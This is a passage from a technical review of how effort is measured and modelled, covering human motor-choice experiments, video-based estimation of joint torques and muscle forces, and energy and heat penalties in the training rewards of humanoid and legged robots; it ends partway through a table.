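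The lack of a distance effect is harder to explain by energy use, because moving farther against the same force requires more mechanical work. People also preferred reaches towards the midline of the body, and accepted 0.9 to 1.5 newtons more resistance to make them. Morel and colleagues suggest this is because the muscles that pull inward are stronger. Felt effort may therefore depend on how close a muscle is to its limit, so two people producing the same torque may not feel the same effort.

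They favour a cost on the squared motor command, summed over time. It fits the effects of force and duration, and it resembles the effort terms that motor-control researchers already use. Such a cost should also make faster movements more effortful, because accelerating the arm faster takes more torque, but people showed no sign of this. The researchers respond that the robot's resistance required much more torque than the arm's inertia did. An experiment with weak resistance would better test whether speed matters.

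Other choice experiments have produced different formulas for effort. Morel and colleagues describe one by Körding and colleagues in which people pushed back against a force without moving. Effort rose as force times duration to the power 1.1, which is nearly linear. In experiments where people squeezed a handle for money, some researchers found that effort grew with the square of force, and others found an S-shaped curve. Measuring effort against money is difficult because people tend to accept any moderate effort to get it, so their choices reveal little until the force approaches their maximum. An effort cost inferred from one kind of choice may therefore not apply to another.

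### What speed reveals about time and effort

A slower reach usually takes less force, so someone who cared only about force would move extremely slowly. People don't, and one explanation is that they also dislike delay. Let E(D, T) be the effort of reaching a distance D in time T, and let G(T) be the cost of taking that long. The best duration is the one at which another moment would save exactly as much effort as it costs in delay:

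G′(T) = −∂E/∂T

In 2016, Bastien Berret and Frédéric Jean used this condition to infer the cost of time from recorded movements. They assumed an effort cost, so they could compute the right-hand side for each recorded distance and duration. Longer reaches take more time, so a set of distances gives the cost of an extra moment at a range of durations, and adding up these costs gives G. The method doesn't assume a particular form for the cost of time. They found that for eye movements, each extra moment costs less than the one before, while for reaching, the cost of an extra moment first rose steeply with duration and then fell slowly.

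The answer depends on the effort cost they assumed. Suppose a person takes 0.4 seconds to reach 10 centimetres and 0.8 seconds to reach 40, with the same shape of speed curve. For a single joint without gravity, absolute work is proportional to D²/T², squared torque to D²/T³ and squared torque change to D²/T⁵. The condition above then gives a different cost of time for each of the three.

| Assumed effort cost | Price of an extra moment at 0.8 s, compared with 0.4 s | Implied attitude to delay |
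|---|---|---|
| Absolute work | 2 times | Growing impatience |
| Squared torque | The same | Constant impatience |
| Squared torque change | One quarter | Fading impatience |

The reaches are identical in all three rows. Recording more distances would trace each cost of time in more detail but would not show which is right. The scale ambiguity also remains, because doubling both E and G leaves every duration unchanged. Concern for accuracy can also slow a person down.

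In the same year, Reza Shadmehr, Helen Huang and Alaa Ahmed proposed that effort in decisions is simply metabolic energy. They measured the energy of reaching and found that it is lowest at a moderate speed, because a very slow reach keeps the muscles active for longer. In their model, people choose the duration that maximises

(R − E(T))/(1 + γT)

where R is the value of the reward in units of energy and γ measures impatience. The denominator reduces the importance of both reward and effort as the movement takes longer.

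For example, if E(T) = T + 1/T and γ = 1, the least-energy duration is 1. If R = 7, the best duration is 0.5 and the movement uses 25% more energy than necessary. If R = 14, the best duration is 0.33 and the movement uses 67% more. The model can explain why people and other animals move faster towards things they want, even though this wastes energy. In this model, a fast movement may come from a valuable goal, a high γ or a low cost of effort.

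Speed is poor evidence for the discounting of effort, the model's most unusual feature. If delay reduced only the value of the reward and effort counted in full, the best durations in the example would be 0.49 and 0.34 instead of 0.50 and 0.33. Choices between forces of different durations are more informative, because discounting implies that the longer a constant force is held, the less each additional moment adds to the felt effort. Morel and colleagues note that discounting could not explain their own results, because they kept all trials the same length.

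Walking speed is ambiguous in another way, because energy alone can explain why people don't walk very slowly. If walking at speed v uses energy at a rate a + bv², the energy used per metre is a/v + bv, which is lowest at v = √(a/b). A person who also values each second saved as much as c units of energy should walk at √((a + c)/b). If a device lowers a and b by the same fraction, someone minimising only energy per metre should keep the same speed, while someone who also values time should speed up.

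In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy for older adults*, participants walked 7.8% faster on average when their exoskeletons assisted them than when the devices applied no torque, and used 19.2% less energy per second. They appear to have taken part of the benefit as speed and part as reduced effort, as someone who values both would. But the assistance may not have lowered a and b equally, in which case saving energy per metre could also explain the change. Assisted walking was only 3.6% faster than walking in normal shoes, and the difference was not statistically significant.

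### Energy, felt effort or neither

The best evidence that people minimise metabolic energy comes from steady walking. Walking uses a lot of energy, each step resembles the last, and a person has minutes to notice that one gait uses less energy than another. A reach ends in under a second and uses little energy, and the person is mainly trying to hit a target. Selinger and colleagues point out that learning in such tasks seems to reduce errors first and energy later. People may therefore minimise energy in walking but not in reaching, in which case an effort weight inferred from one would not apply to the other.

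This explanation doesn't fully account for the 2010 reaching study. Its participants ignored the lower-energy path even after practising it, whereas walkers ignored the lower-energy gait until they had experienced it. Either the participants could not sense the difference in energy, or it mattered less to them than moving in the usual way.

Felt effort is the better candidate when people consciously compare movements. Like energy use, it increases with force and duration, and Summerside and Ahmed found that the two roughly agree on average. An experimenter could separate them by adjusting two reaches until they use the same energy and then asking which one people prefer. However, measuring energy through breath analysis would require people to repeat each reach for several minutes, and by then fatigue could have changed how effortful it feels.

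The effort term in a fitted model may also reflect a penalty that the brain uses only to choose among equivalent movements. *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (Ritz, Leng and Shenhav, 2021) discusses the proposal that effort costs serve to make motor planning solvable. Many combinations of muscle forces produce the same torque, and even a tiny penalty on large commands is enough to select one. A person whose brain used such a penalty would move as if they were economising, but might not give up any time or money to avoid the effort.

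## Estimating effort from video, by people and by software

People often judge effort by eye, such as when they notice that a stranger's suitcase is heavy. Software can now estimate joint torques and muscle forces numerically from ordinary video. Forces are invisible, so both kinds of estimate depend on posture, motion and context.

### Weight judged from moving points of light

In *Visual perception of lifted weight*, Runeson and Frykholm (1981) showed observers videotapes of a person lifting and carrying a box, with only 21 bright patches visible on the person and the box. The observers could judge the box's weight even though they could not see strain in the person's face or muscles.

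In *Kinematic specification of dynamics as an informational basis for person-and-action perception*, Runeson and Frykholm (1983) explained this by the mechanics of balance. Geoffrey Bingham, who later tested which features of a lift carry information about weight, lists three that they proposed: two ways of leaning to stay balanced, and the path of the box.

Simple statics shows how much a lean can reveal. Suppose a person of mass M holds a box of mass m at a distance d in front of the point over which they normally balance. To keep the combined centre of mass over that point, they have to move their own centre of mass back by

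s = (m/M)d

A 70-kilogram person holding a 10-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front leans back by 5.7 centimetres. A 35-kilogram child holding a 5-kilogram box at the same distance leans back equally far. The lean therefore gives the box's mass only relative to the person's, and an observer needs other information to estimate it in kilograms.

David Gilden and Dennis Proffitt suggested in 1989 that the original result might be an artefact, because the experiments had included a reference weight that observers could use to scale what they saw. In later experiments, handling a known weight reduced observers' random errors as much as the reference did, so the reference wasn't essential. But the handled weight and the reference both supply the missing scale, so the later result doesn't show how observers used the motion itself.

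Runeson and Frykholm held that a lifter's motion is specific to the forces behind it, so observers can perceive the weight of the box directly. Their critics held that observers apply rules of thumb to simple cues, such as taking a slow lift to mean a heavy box. Runeson and Frykholm recognised that a lifter could exploit such a rule by lifting an empty box slowly.

Mechanics alone doesn't fully support the stronger claim. If the 70-kilogram person doesn't lean, the 10-kilogram box moves the combined centre of mass forward only 5 centimetres, so it stays over the feet. A 30-kilogram box would move it 12 centimetres, close to the toes, which makes leaning hard to avoid. With light boxes, observers have to rely on how people usually stand as well as what balance requires.

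Valenti and Costall (1997) found in six studies that people could distinguish lifted weights well from still photographs (*Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays*). A photograph can show how a lifter leans but not how fast they lift, so speed can't be the only cue people use.

People are better at ranking weights than at estimating them. Observers who watched lifters of different sizes and sexes underestimated the weight of a 20-kilogram box by more than 5 kilograms, and tended to overestimate the weight of light boxes. *The relative influences of movement kinematics and extrinsic object characteristics* reviews research in which an object's visible size also influenced judgements of its weight. A researcher could therefore use observers' ratings to tell which of two lifts took more effort, but not to measure reliably how much more.

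### Value judged from effort

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) studied a related question, whether infants infer the value of a goal from the effort someone accepts to reach it. They showed 80 infants an animated character that could approach either of two others. To reach one, the character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The character then stood at an equal distance from both, with nothing in the way, and chose one.

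Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. Here they looked longer when the character chose the target it had been willing to put less effort into reaching. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps.

| Obstacle | Infants | Features held equal | Looking time, lower-effort target chosen | Looking time, higher-effort target chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 24 | Duration of the jump | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
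| Ramp | 24 | Length of the path | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gap | 32 | Duration and height of the jump | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Liu and colleagues explain the results with a model in which the character maximises reward minus cost and the infant infers each target's value from the character's choices. If the three barriers cost 1, 2 and 3, the first target is worth between 1 and 2, and the second between 2 and 3. The second is therefore worth more, even though the character reached both equally often. The inference depends on the refusals, because a successful jump alone shows only that the target was worth at least the cost of the jump.

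No single feature of the path, such as height or length, explains all three experiments. But the more valued target always lay beyond a larger version of the same obstacle, so infants could have used a rule about obstacle size without any idea of effort. Liu and colleagues compared their model with simpler ones and found that only the full model explained these results and several earlier ones. They leave open whether infants think of cost as felt exertion or as physical force and work.

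The infants saw the obstacles, so they could rank the efforts required before the character moved and had to infer only the value. Learning how much a person minds effort is harder because the observer must separate two unknowns, as in the earlier example of choosing between two targets.

### From video to muscle forces

Software has to estimate the physical quantities one after another. A widely used example is OpenCap, a free system that works with two or more iPhones or iPads. Uhlrich, Falisse and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCap*, describe how it works:

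1. A neural network finds 20 points on the body, such as the knees and wrists, in every frame of each video. The program combines the camera views to locate these points in three dimensions.
2. A second network, which learned from 108 hours of motion-capture data, uses those 20 points and the person's height and weight to estimate the positions of 43 markers, like those used in a laboratory.
3. The program scales a standard skeleton to fit the person and finds the joint angles that best match the markers.
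4. A simulation of the body follows those joint angles. It calculates the ground forces, joint torques and muscle activations together, using springy spheres under the feet to represent contact with the floor.

Estimating energy also requires a muscle energy model, which converts the simulated activations into heat and work. The table separates the measurements from the assumptions.

| Estimate | New data | Main assumptions |
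|---|---|---|
| Body pose | Video and camera positions | The person looks enough like those in the training data |
| Skeleton | Standing pose, height and weight | Standard joint structure and distribution of mass |
| Joint angles | None | Rigid segments and joints with limited directions of movement |
| Ground forces | None | A model of foot contact; no unmodelled outside forces |
| Joint torques | None | Correct segment masses and ground forces |
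| Muscle forces | None | Muscle geometry and strength, and a cost that people minimise |
| Energy | None | A correct energy model and correct muscle activity |

The program uses no new measurements after scaling the skeleton. This can be acceptable for estimating net torque, but estimating muscle forces and energy also requires assumptions about behaviour.

OpenCap's standard model has 80 muscles for the legs but uses simple motors to turn the back, shoulders and elbows. It therefore provides no arm-muscle forces, such as those used to reach for a cup.

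### How the errors grow

Uhlrich and colleagues tested OpenCap with two phones on ten healthy adults and compared its estimates with measurements from reflective markers and force plates. The table gives the average errors. For forces and torques, each percentage is relative to how much the measured quantity varied during the movement.

| Estimate | Walking | Squatting | Rising from a chair | Jumping down from a box and up again |
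|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 4.1° | 4.1° | 4.7° | 5.1° |
| Vertical ground force | 7.5% | 20% | 13% | 14% |
| Forward or backward ground force | 6.7% | 38% | 31% | 17% |
| Sideways ground force | 17% | 85% | 111% | 29% |
| Joint torques | 19% | 45% | 60% | 25% |

Joint angles are about equally accurate in all four activities, but the relative errors in force and torque vary greatly. Some of the largest percentage errors arise because the quantity barely changes, as with sideways force when someone rises from a chair. The average torque error across activities was 1.2% of body weight times height, or about 14 newton-metres for the average participant.

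Small errors in position can cause large errors in torque because the body is heavy. If the software places the centre of mass of a 70-kilogram person 1 centimetre too far forward relative to the feet, the estimated ankle torque rises by about 7 newton-metres. Differentiating noisy positions to get acceleration amplifies the noise, which adds to the error in torque.

The comparison also misses one source of error, because Uhlrich and colleagues scaled the same standard skeleton to calculate the reference torques. If a person's thigh is unusually heavy for their size, both sets of torques could be wrong in the same direction.

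To check muscle activity, the OpenCap study recorded EMG from two muscles at the front of each thigh. Participants squatted either normally or with less force under the left foot. OpenCap's estimated activations distinguished symmetrical from asymmetrical squats with 75% accuracy, compared with 70% for simulations based on markers and force plates. With ten people and two conditions, that is a difference of one case in 20. Such a small gap suggests that better recordings of motion and ground force would not have helped much, and that much of the remaining error came from how both methods estimate muscle activity.

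Newer systems need only one camera. *OpenCap Monocular* (Gilon, Miller and Uhlrich, 2026) reports average errors of 4.8° in joint angles and 3.4 centimetres in the position of the pelvis. The two-phone system's errors were 4.5° and 1.2 centimetres, although that test included jumps. Distance is harder to judge from a single camera, so the user enters the person's height and the software assumes that feet on the ground don't slide. For walking, a network trained on other people's movements predicts the ground forces, with accuracy similar to or better than that of the two-phone system.

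These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Gilon and colleagues appear to have tested the method on the same previously published OpenCap recordings they used to adjust its settings separately for each activity. *MetricPose* (2026) tested another one-camera method on these recordings and found an average joint-position error of 42.8 millimetres, compared with 38.9 for two-phone OpenCap, so one-camera pose estimates are now close to two-camera ones.

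Other programs skip the intermediate steps. In *Learning human joint torques from pixels*, Chen and Cheng (2026) trained a network to predict torques directly from video. Its error was 40% lower than that of the next best method tested, but still 1.76 newton-metres per kilogram of body mass. If this is an average per joint, that is about 123 newton-metres for a 70-kilogram person, more than eight times OpenCap's error. The tests used different movements, so the comparison is rough, but direct prediction doesn't yet appear to be more accurate than simulation.

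Accuracy is also much worse for the arms than for the legs. *Validations and applications of markerless motion capture using OpenCap* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, 23 of which compared OpenCap with a reference system. Typical errors in measuring how far the hip, knee and ankle bend were 6° to 7°. The two studies that measured the upper limbs found errors of 14° to 30° for bending.

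Errors this large can distort even an estimate of the torque needed to hold an arm still. The straight arm from the earlier example takes 7.6 newton-metres to hold out horizontally and 5.4 to hold at 45° below the horizontal. If the estimated angle is wrong by 20° in the second position, the calculated torque is either 3.2 or 6.9. A researcher who squares torque to measure effort would get either 36% or 164% of the true value.

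### Loads that a camera cannot weigh

Even perfect joint angles don't reveal the weight of an object. Suppose a person holds a 5-kilogram box in one hand, with the forearm level and the box's centre 0.3 metres from the elbow. The box adds

5 × 9.81 × 0.3 = 14.7 newton-metres

to the torque at the elbow, without any change in posture. If the forearm weighs 1.43 kilograms and its centre of mass is 15 centimetres from the elbow, holding it up takes only 2.1 newton-metres. The true torque is therefore eight times what an observer would calculate without the box, and the true squared torque is 64 times as large.

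This error also distorts the preferences an observer infers. Suppose the person puts the box down once the accumulated squared torque, multiplied by an effort weight, exceeds the value of continuing to hold it. An observer who leaves the box out of the torque calculation would infer an effort weight 64 times too high, making a person with an ordinary dislike of effort seem far lazier than they are.

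Video of the whole body gives some evidence about the load. If a 70-kilogram person holds the box 40 centimetres in front and fully compensates by leaning, their centre of mass moves back by 2.9 centimetres. But this shift is smaller than the typical error in a joint's position, and the person can stay balanced without leaning. More frames won't necessarily help, because the software may misplace the body in the same direction in every frame.

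A force plate would register the extra 49 newtons from the box. Software that estimates ground forces from video can't detect them in the same way, because its simulated feet support only the mass in the model. If the model omits the box, the estimated ground forces will be wrong even though they are consistent with the estimated motion.

Recognising the object or activity can reduce this problem. Lauer (2026), in *From Pixels to Newtons*, trained a program to predict the forces inside hip and knee joints. With only motion and body shape as input, its average error was 16.3% of the peak force. A short description of the activity reduced this to 13.5%, and features that another network extracted from the video reduced it to 12.9%. Lauer notes that walking with and without crutches, for example, can involve similar poses but very different forces.

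Context improves the program's guess but doesn't measure the individual case. A crutch in the picture suggests that the leg carries less weight, but people may lean on a crutch lightly or heavily. Similarly, a box's appearance suggests its likely weight but doesn't show whether it is full.

### Measuring contact forces

Sensors at the point of contact can supply the missing force. If F is the force that an object exerts on the hand, the earlier equation for joint torque gains a final term:

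τ = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) − J(q)ᵀF

The matrix J(q) converts joint velocities into hand velocity, and its transpose, J(q)ᵀ, converts a force at the hand into the torque it exerts at each joint. For the box above, the downward force is 49 newtons and the lever arm is 0.3 metres, so the last term adds the missing 14.7 newton-metres at the elbow.

An instrumented glove can provide F, but many designs measure only pressure perpendicular to the skin. If the box rests on both palms, each glove measures half its weight, or 24.5 newtons. If the person instead presses both palms against the sides of the box, friction holds it up. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each hand must press inward with at least 49 newtons. A pressure glove would give the same reading for a lighter box that the person squeezed harder than necessary.

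A handle or gripper with a sensor that measures force in all three directions avoids this problem because it also records the force along the surface. It can also detect effort that a force plate misses. When two palms press against opposite sides of a box, their inward forces cancel, so the squeeze changes neither the box's motion nor the force on the floor. The arms must still produce torque to maintain it.

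In the reaching study by Huang and colleagues, measurements from the force sensor in the robot handle showed continued learning that was barely visible in the hand's path.

Lauer trained a program to estimate the force on hip and knee joints from video. The data paired video of patients with 2,600 force recordings transmitted by sensors in their artificial joints, and covered 26 people and 25 kinds of activity. For people whose data was not used in training, the average error was 0.32 times body weight at the hip and 0.23 at the knee. Lauer describes this as similar to the accuracy of laboratory simulations that use much more equipment.

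These forces contain information about effort that net torque lacks. The bag described earlier can be held with or without opposition from the muscles that straighten the elbow. If the muscles on both sides act 4 centimetres from the joint's centre, those that bend the elbow pull with 250 newtons when those that straighten it rest. With co-contraction, they pull with 500 newtons against 250, so the two groups together press the joint surfaces together about three times as hard.

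A program that predicts joint forces from video can't recover all of this information. If two people look the same on video but one co-contracts more, the program will predict the same force for both. A network trained directly on EMG or oxygen measurements would have the same problem. The two ways of holding the bag required squared muscle torques of 100 and 500. If half the people in the training data held it each way, the prediction with the least squared error would be 300, which is wrong for everyone. Such predictions could still help estimate average effort across a large group.

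The accuracy of Lauer's program also fell when the people and movements changed. On four patients from an independent project, the typical error was 0.45 times body weight, more than double that for the original knee patients. The sensors and test conditions also differed, which may explain part of the increase. All the training data came from people with artificial joints, and sensors can't easily measure the same forces in a healthy hip or knee.

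### The effort cost inside the estimates

OpenCap's simulation, like other common methods of estimating muscle forces, assumes that people economise on effort. It chooses muscle activations to minimise their squares, the squared commands to the motors in the model's back and arms, and the differences between the simulated motion and the motion estimated from video. The one-camera version also minimises squared activations.

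Suppose two muscles bend a joint and can produce 20 and 10 newton-metres at full activation. The person needs 10 newton-metres and activates the stronger muscle to 0.3 and the weaker one to 0.4. An analyst who doesn't measure muscle activity will get a different answer depending on which common assumption they make.

| Assumption | Stronger muscle | Weaker muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared activations | 0.40 | 0.20 |
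| Smallest sum of cubed activations | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Lowest possible maximum activation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| What the person did | 0.30 | 0.40 |

All four rows produce the required 10 newton-metres. If the analyst chooses the first assumption and then tests which cost best explains the estimated activations, squared activation will fit perfectly. Recording a thousand more movements won't change the result, because the software will apply the same rule to each one.

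The assumption that people save effort can also affect estimates of joint torque, because OpenCap's simulation may depart slightly from the estimated motion if this reduces muscle activation enough. A person who moved with unnecessary effort could therefore appear to move more efficiently than they did, in their torques as well as their muscle activity. Inverse dynamics with measured ground forces doesn't have this problem, because it calculates torque without that assumption.

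Video software can introduce a similar bias towards smoothness. When Gilon and colleagues refine the pose estimates, they penalise joint velocity to remove errors such as sudden jumps. This makes the estimated movement more realistic, but it may also remove real irregularities. If a researcher finds that people prefer smooth movements, some of that apparent preference may come from the software.

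Networks trained on simulated muscle forces inherit the assumed cost even if it never appears in their own calculations. Lauer's more general criticism is that such a network can be no more accurate than the simulation it imitates, and that testing it against the same simulation won't reveal the simulation's errors. Muscle models can be very sensitive to their settings. Lauer cites work in which uncertainty about muscle and tendon properties changed the predicted knee force in a squat by up to 2.1 times body weight.

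EMG can test an assumed cost function independently, but only where other cost functions would predict different muscle activity. OpenCap's squat test is weak in this respect, because almost any reasonable effort cost predicts less activity in a thigh that supports less weight. Detecting that asymmetry therefore isn't evidence for squared activation in particular. A stronger test would measure several muscles that can contribute to the same torque, in tasks where squared activation, cubed activation and the other candidates predict different patterns of activity.

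When EMG isn't available, a researcher can repeat the analysis with several muscle-sharing rules. If one group of patients appears to use more muscular effort than another under squared activation, cubed activation and the lowest-maximum rule, that finding is less likely to depend on the choice of rule. But if all the rules leave out extra co-contraction, their agreement can't show that the patients weren't using it.

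## Robots that copy human motion or human costs

A robot that copies a recorded movement has to find its own joint torques, because the person's torques wouldn't suit a body with different masses. Engineers therefore take the motion from the person but decide themselves how strongly the robot should avoid effort.

### Learning to follow a recorded motion

Software first adapts the recording to the robot's body, a step called retargeting. It can copy the person's joint angles or the positions of the hands and feet, but usually not both. If the robot's forearm is relatively short, for example, copying the angles puts the hand in the wrong place.

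The robot then learns to follow the adapted motion by trial and error in simulation. *UniTracker* (2025) describes a typical arrangement for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. A neural network, called the policy, receives the robot's sensor readings and the pose the robot should adopt, and outputs target angles for 23 joints (the researchers lock the wrists). Training adjusts the network to increase its total reward.

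Most of the reward depends on how closely the robot matches the recording. The reward in *PHUMA* (2025), for example, includes the term

0.5e^(−100d²)

where d is the distance in metres between the robot's actual and intended positions. A perfect match earns 0.5, an error of 5 centimetres earns 0.39, and an error of 10 centimetres earns 0.18. Other terms compare rotations and velocities. *MimicAll* (2026) applies one set of such terms to several humanoids, while each robot keeps its own control settings and actuator limits. All these terms describe states, so this part of the reward is the same for a robot that strains and one that moves easily.

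This approach became well known through DeepMimic, a 2018 system by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues in which simulated characters learned to reproduce motion-capture clips. In 2021, Peng and others introduced adversarial motion priors, which reward a general resemblance to the recordings instead of a match at every moment. A second network, the discriminator, receives two successive states and learns to distinguish recorded motion from the robot's own. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, use this method with 127 clips of human walking. The robot earns

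max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4)

where D is the discriminator's output. The reward is 1 when D = 1, which means that the motion resembles the recordings, and 0 when D = −1. The discriminator's inputs include joint angles and velocities but no torques.

In all these systems, a simple controller converts the policy's target angles into torques:

τ = K_p(a − q) − K_d q̇

Here a is the target angle, q is the actual angle, and K_p is the joint's stiffness. Choi and colleagues set K_p to 150 newton-metres per radian at the G1's knee. To hold the knee still against a 60 newton-metre load, the policy must therefore set the target 0.4 radians (23°) away from the actual angle.

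Roboticists call the target angle the action, so their "action-rate penalty" applies to changes in the target, not directly to changes in torque. Moving the target by 0.1 radians changes the torque by 15 newton-metres at the knee but by only 4 at the ankle, because the ankle's stiffness is only 40, yet the penalty is the same for both. If the target stays constant, the action-rate penalty is zero, however much torque the target produces.

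Stiffness also changes a robot's effort without changing its motion much. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) compared two stiffness settings at which a humanoid followed recordings about equally well. The stiffer setting raised the maximum torque by 13% over the whole body and by 41% in the upper body.

### Penalties set by hand

Engineers subtract penalties from the reward to discourage strain and jerky motion. *UniAct* (2025) penalises the size of the G1's torque vector, with a weight of 0.0005, and abrupt changes in the target angles. *CLOT* (2026), a system for controlling humanoids remotely, penalises excessive torques and abrupt changes. *MimicAll* lists penalties on joint velocity and changes in the targets, but none on torque or energy.

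*Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) penalises both torque and mechanical power. Its reference motion comes from an earlier stage of the robot's own training, but the reward has the same structure. The "energy" term in *Beyond Kinematic Tracking* (2026) is a kinematic proxy computed from changes in joint angle.

None of these weights comes from the person in the recording, and they can be very small. The basic reward of Choi and colleagues multiplies the total mechanical power of the motors, Σ|τq̇|, by 0.00002. Their simulated robot uses about 147 watts to walk at 1 metre per second, so the penalty is about 0.003, while the reward for walking at the right speed is up to 1. Eliminating all 147 watts would raise the reward only as much as correcting a speed error of 2.7 centimetres per second.

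Raising the weight on the energy penalty can spoil the gait. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried nine energy weights on BRUCE, a 70-centimetre-tall humanoid. Low weights didn't reduce energy use enough, and high weights made the robot unstable and prone to falls. The researchers then replaced the penalty with a limit on energy use. During training, the algorithm raises the energy weight when the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it when the robot stays below. An engineer can set the limit in joules or watts, which is easier to interpret than a weight.

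Removing an energy penalty altogether can also drastically change how a robot moves. When Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) did this with a simulated four-legged robot in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, the robot tapped the ground rapidly instead of taking normal steps. Such tapping wastes energy and could burn out real motors.

With the energy penalty, training also reduced torque, changes in torque, joint speed, foot slip and the size of the commands, although the reward did not penalise any of these, so one penalty can replace several. Because the costs are correlated, an observer would have trouble inferring which penalty the engineers had used, as with human movement.

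### The cost of a bent knee

An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. Suppose that a robot stands with bent legs and one knee needs 60 newton-metres of torque. If the motor and gearbox together produce 2 newton-metres per ampere, the current is 30 amperes. With a resistance of 0.2 ohms, the heat is

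30² × 0.2 = 180 watts

The robot does no mechanical work, like a person holding a cup still. If it straightens its leg until the knee needs only 15 newton-metres, the heat falls to 11 watts. These values are illustrative, but a motionless joint can use as much power as a humanoid's motors deliver in walking.

The table shows the penalty that four of the rewards above would give for holding this bent knee if no other joint needed torque. The penalties are not comparable between systems because the rewards have different scales.

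| Reward | Effort-related penalties | Charge from torque and power terms |
|---|---|---|
| *MimicAll* | Joint velocity, change in target | 0 |
| Choi and colleagues | Power, joint velocity, joint acceleration, change in target | 0 |
| *UniAct* | Torque, change in target | 0.03 |
| *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* | Torque, power, size of commands | 0.18 |

A penalty on mechanical power alone does not fall when a standing robot straightens its legs. The two torque penalties do, but they grow in proportion to torque, while heat grows with the square of torque.

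A robot can overheat even when it uses little energy in total, because a single hot motor is enough to stop it. Suppose one posture puts 60 newton-metres on one motor and none on another, while a second posture puts 45 on each. With the same motor values, the first posture produces 180 watts of heat in one motor, while the second produces 101 watts in each, or about 202 in total. The second posture therefore drains the battery faster but keeps the hottest motor cooler.

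In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that penalizes motor heating in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Temperature changes too slowly to guide training directly. Ten extra watts warm one of the robot's motors by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by roughly 20 degrees in the long run. They therefore trained with a thermal model that calculates the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. The penalty depends mainly on the hottest of these predicted temperatures.

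*Olaf* (2025) tested a temperature reward on a robot version of the Disney snowman that follows the character's animated movements. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) also tested one, on a four-legged walking robot.

| Robot and task | Without a heat term | With a heat term |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped with a 3 kg load, 1 m/s | Overheated after 7 minutes | Walked for over 26 minutes, until the battery ran out |
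| Go2 with a 5 kg load, 1 m/s | Overheated after 19 minutes | Walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out |
| Olaf, moving its head | Neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds | Motor warmed much more slowly; slightly larger tracking error |

A cooler room probably doesn't explain the Go2's improvement, since the room was warmer for the long walk (26 °C) than for the short one (22 °C). The comparison from the outdoor tests with the 3-kilogram load is less exact because the initial temperatures differed.

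Heat limits humanoids too. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026), the robot's protection system stopped its motors after about 50 metres of running, and the robot fell. The engineers added a torque penalty as a proxy for heat, metal plates to carry heat away from the motors, and a program that slowed the robot as its motors warmed up.

### Human economy on a robot's body

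People also use energy to hold a squat, so both people and robots have reason to avoid standing with bent knees. But other movements that take little energy for a person can take a lot for a robot.

One reason is that robots usually lack tendons. When a person walks, the Achilles tendon stretches, stores energy and returns it as the foot pushes off. If a robot has only a motor at the ankle, the motor has to supply that push directly. Choi and colleagues compared how people and the G1 divide positive work, which adds energy to the motion, among three pairs of leg joints. The robot's figures are shares of the total work by these joints. The human figures are approximate ranges, so they need not add to 100%.

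| Walker | Ankle | Knee | Hip |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40–50% | 14–17% | 40–50% |
| G1 without human recordings | 5% | 31% | 64% |
| G1 with the human motion prior | 11% | 17% | 72% |

The prior brought the knee's share of the work close to the human range, but the work shifted more to the hip than to the ankle. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) likewise found that a humanoid did more positive work at the knee than people do and less at the ankle. A robot can therefore copy much of a person's posture and timing without dividing the work among its joints as the person does.

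The comparison somewhat overstates the difference in motor effort, because the human figures include energy returned by tendons, while the robot's include only work done by its motors.

Size and mass distribution also matter. For legs with the same shape and mass distribution, the natural period of a free swing is proportional to the square root of leg length. If a 1.7-metre person's leg swings back and forth in 1.5 seconds, the leg of a 0.7-metre robot would take about 1 second. A robot that copied the person's timing would have to use torque to slow its leg.

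Gearboxes change how much energy a motor uses to hold a joint still. Doubling the gear ratio in the bent-knee example would halve the current and reduce the heat from 180 watts to 45. The Go2 has an extra gear ratio of 1.917 at the knee. In the model of Ségas and colleagues, this reduces the motor's heat at a given joint torque to 27% of what it would be without the extra gearing.

Higher gear ratios have drawbacks when the joint moves. The motor has to turn faster, and its inertia, measured at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio. A gearbox with enough friction can hold a load with no current, so holding still takes no motor power but moving takes a lot. To save energy, a robot with such a gearbox should pause in postures that a person would find tiring.

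Braking also affects energy use differently in people and in the Go2. A person's muscles use energy to resist a movement, and the heat they produce is lost. When the Go2 brakes a joint, energy can return to the electrical supply. The usual measure of mechanical cost sums |τq̇|, which counts braking as much as pushing and so does not match how this robot's battery drains.

### Imitated gaits and economical gaits

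Despite these differences, Choi and colleagues found that copying people can save energy, at least compared with a policy trained with a weak energy penalty. They trained the G1 with and without the human motion prior, and with and without a temporary aid designed to help it find an energy-efficient gait.

The aid tilted gravity by up to 5° early in training, as if the robot were walking down a gentle slope. It also penalized positive work, at 25 times the weight of the basic power penalty, and rewarded the robot for keeping its speed within a broad range. The researchers removed all three before training ended, so the policies with and without the aid finished under the same reward.

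The table gives the cost of transport, which here means mechanical work divided by body weight and distance, for walking forward.

| Training | Cost in simulation | Simulated attempts that made no progress | Cost on the robot |
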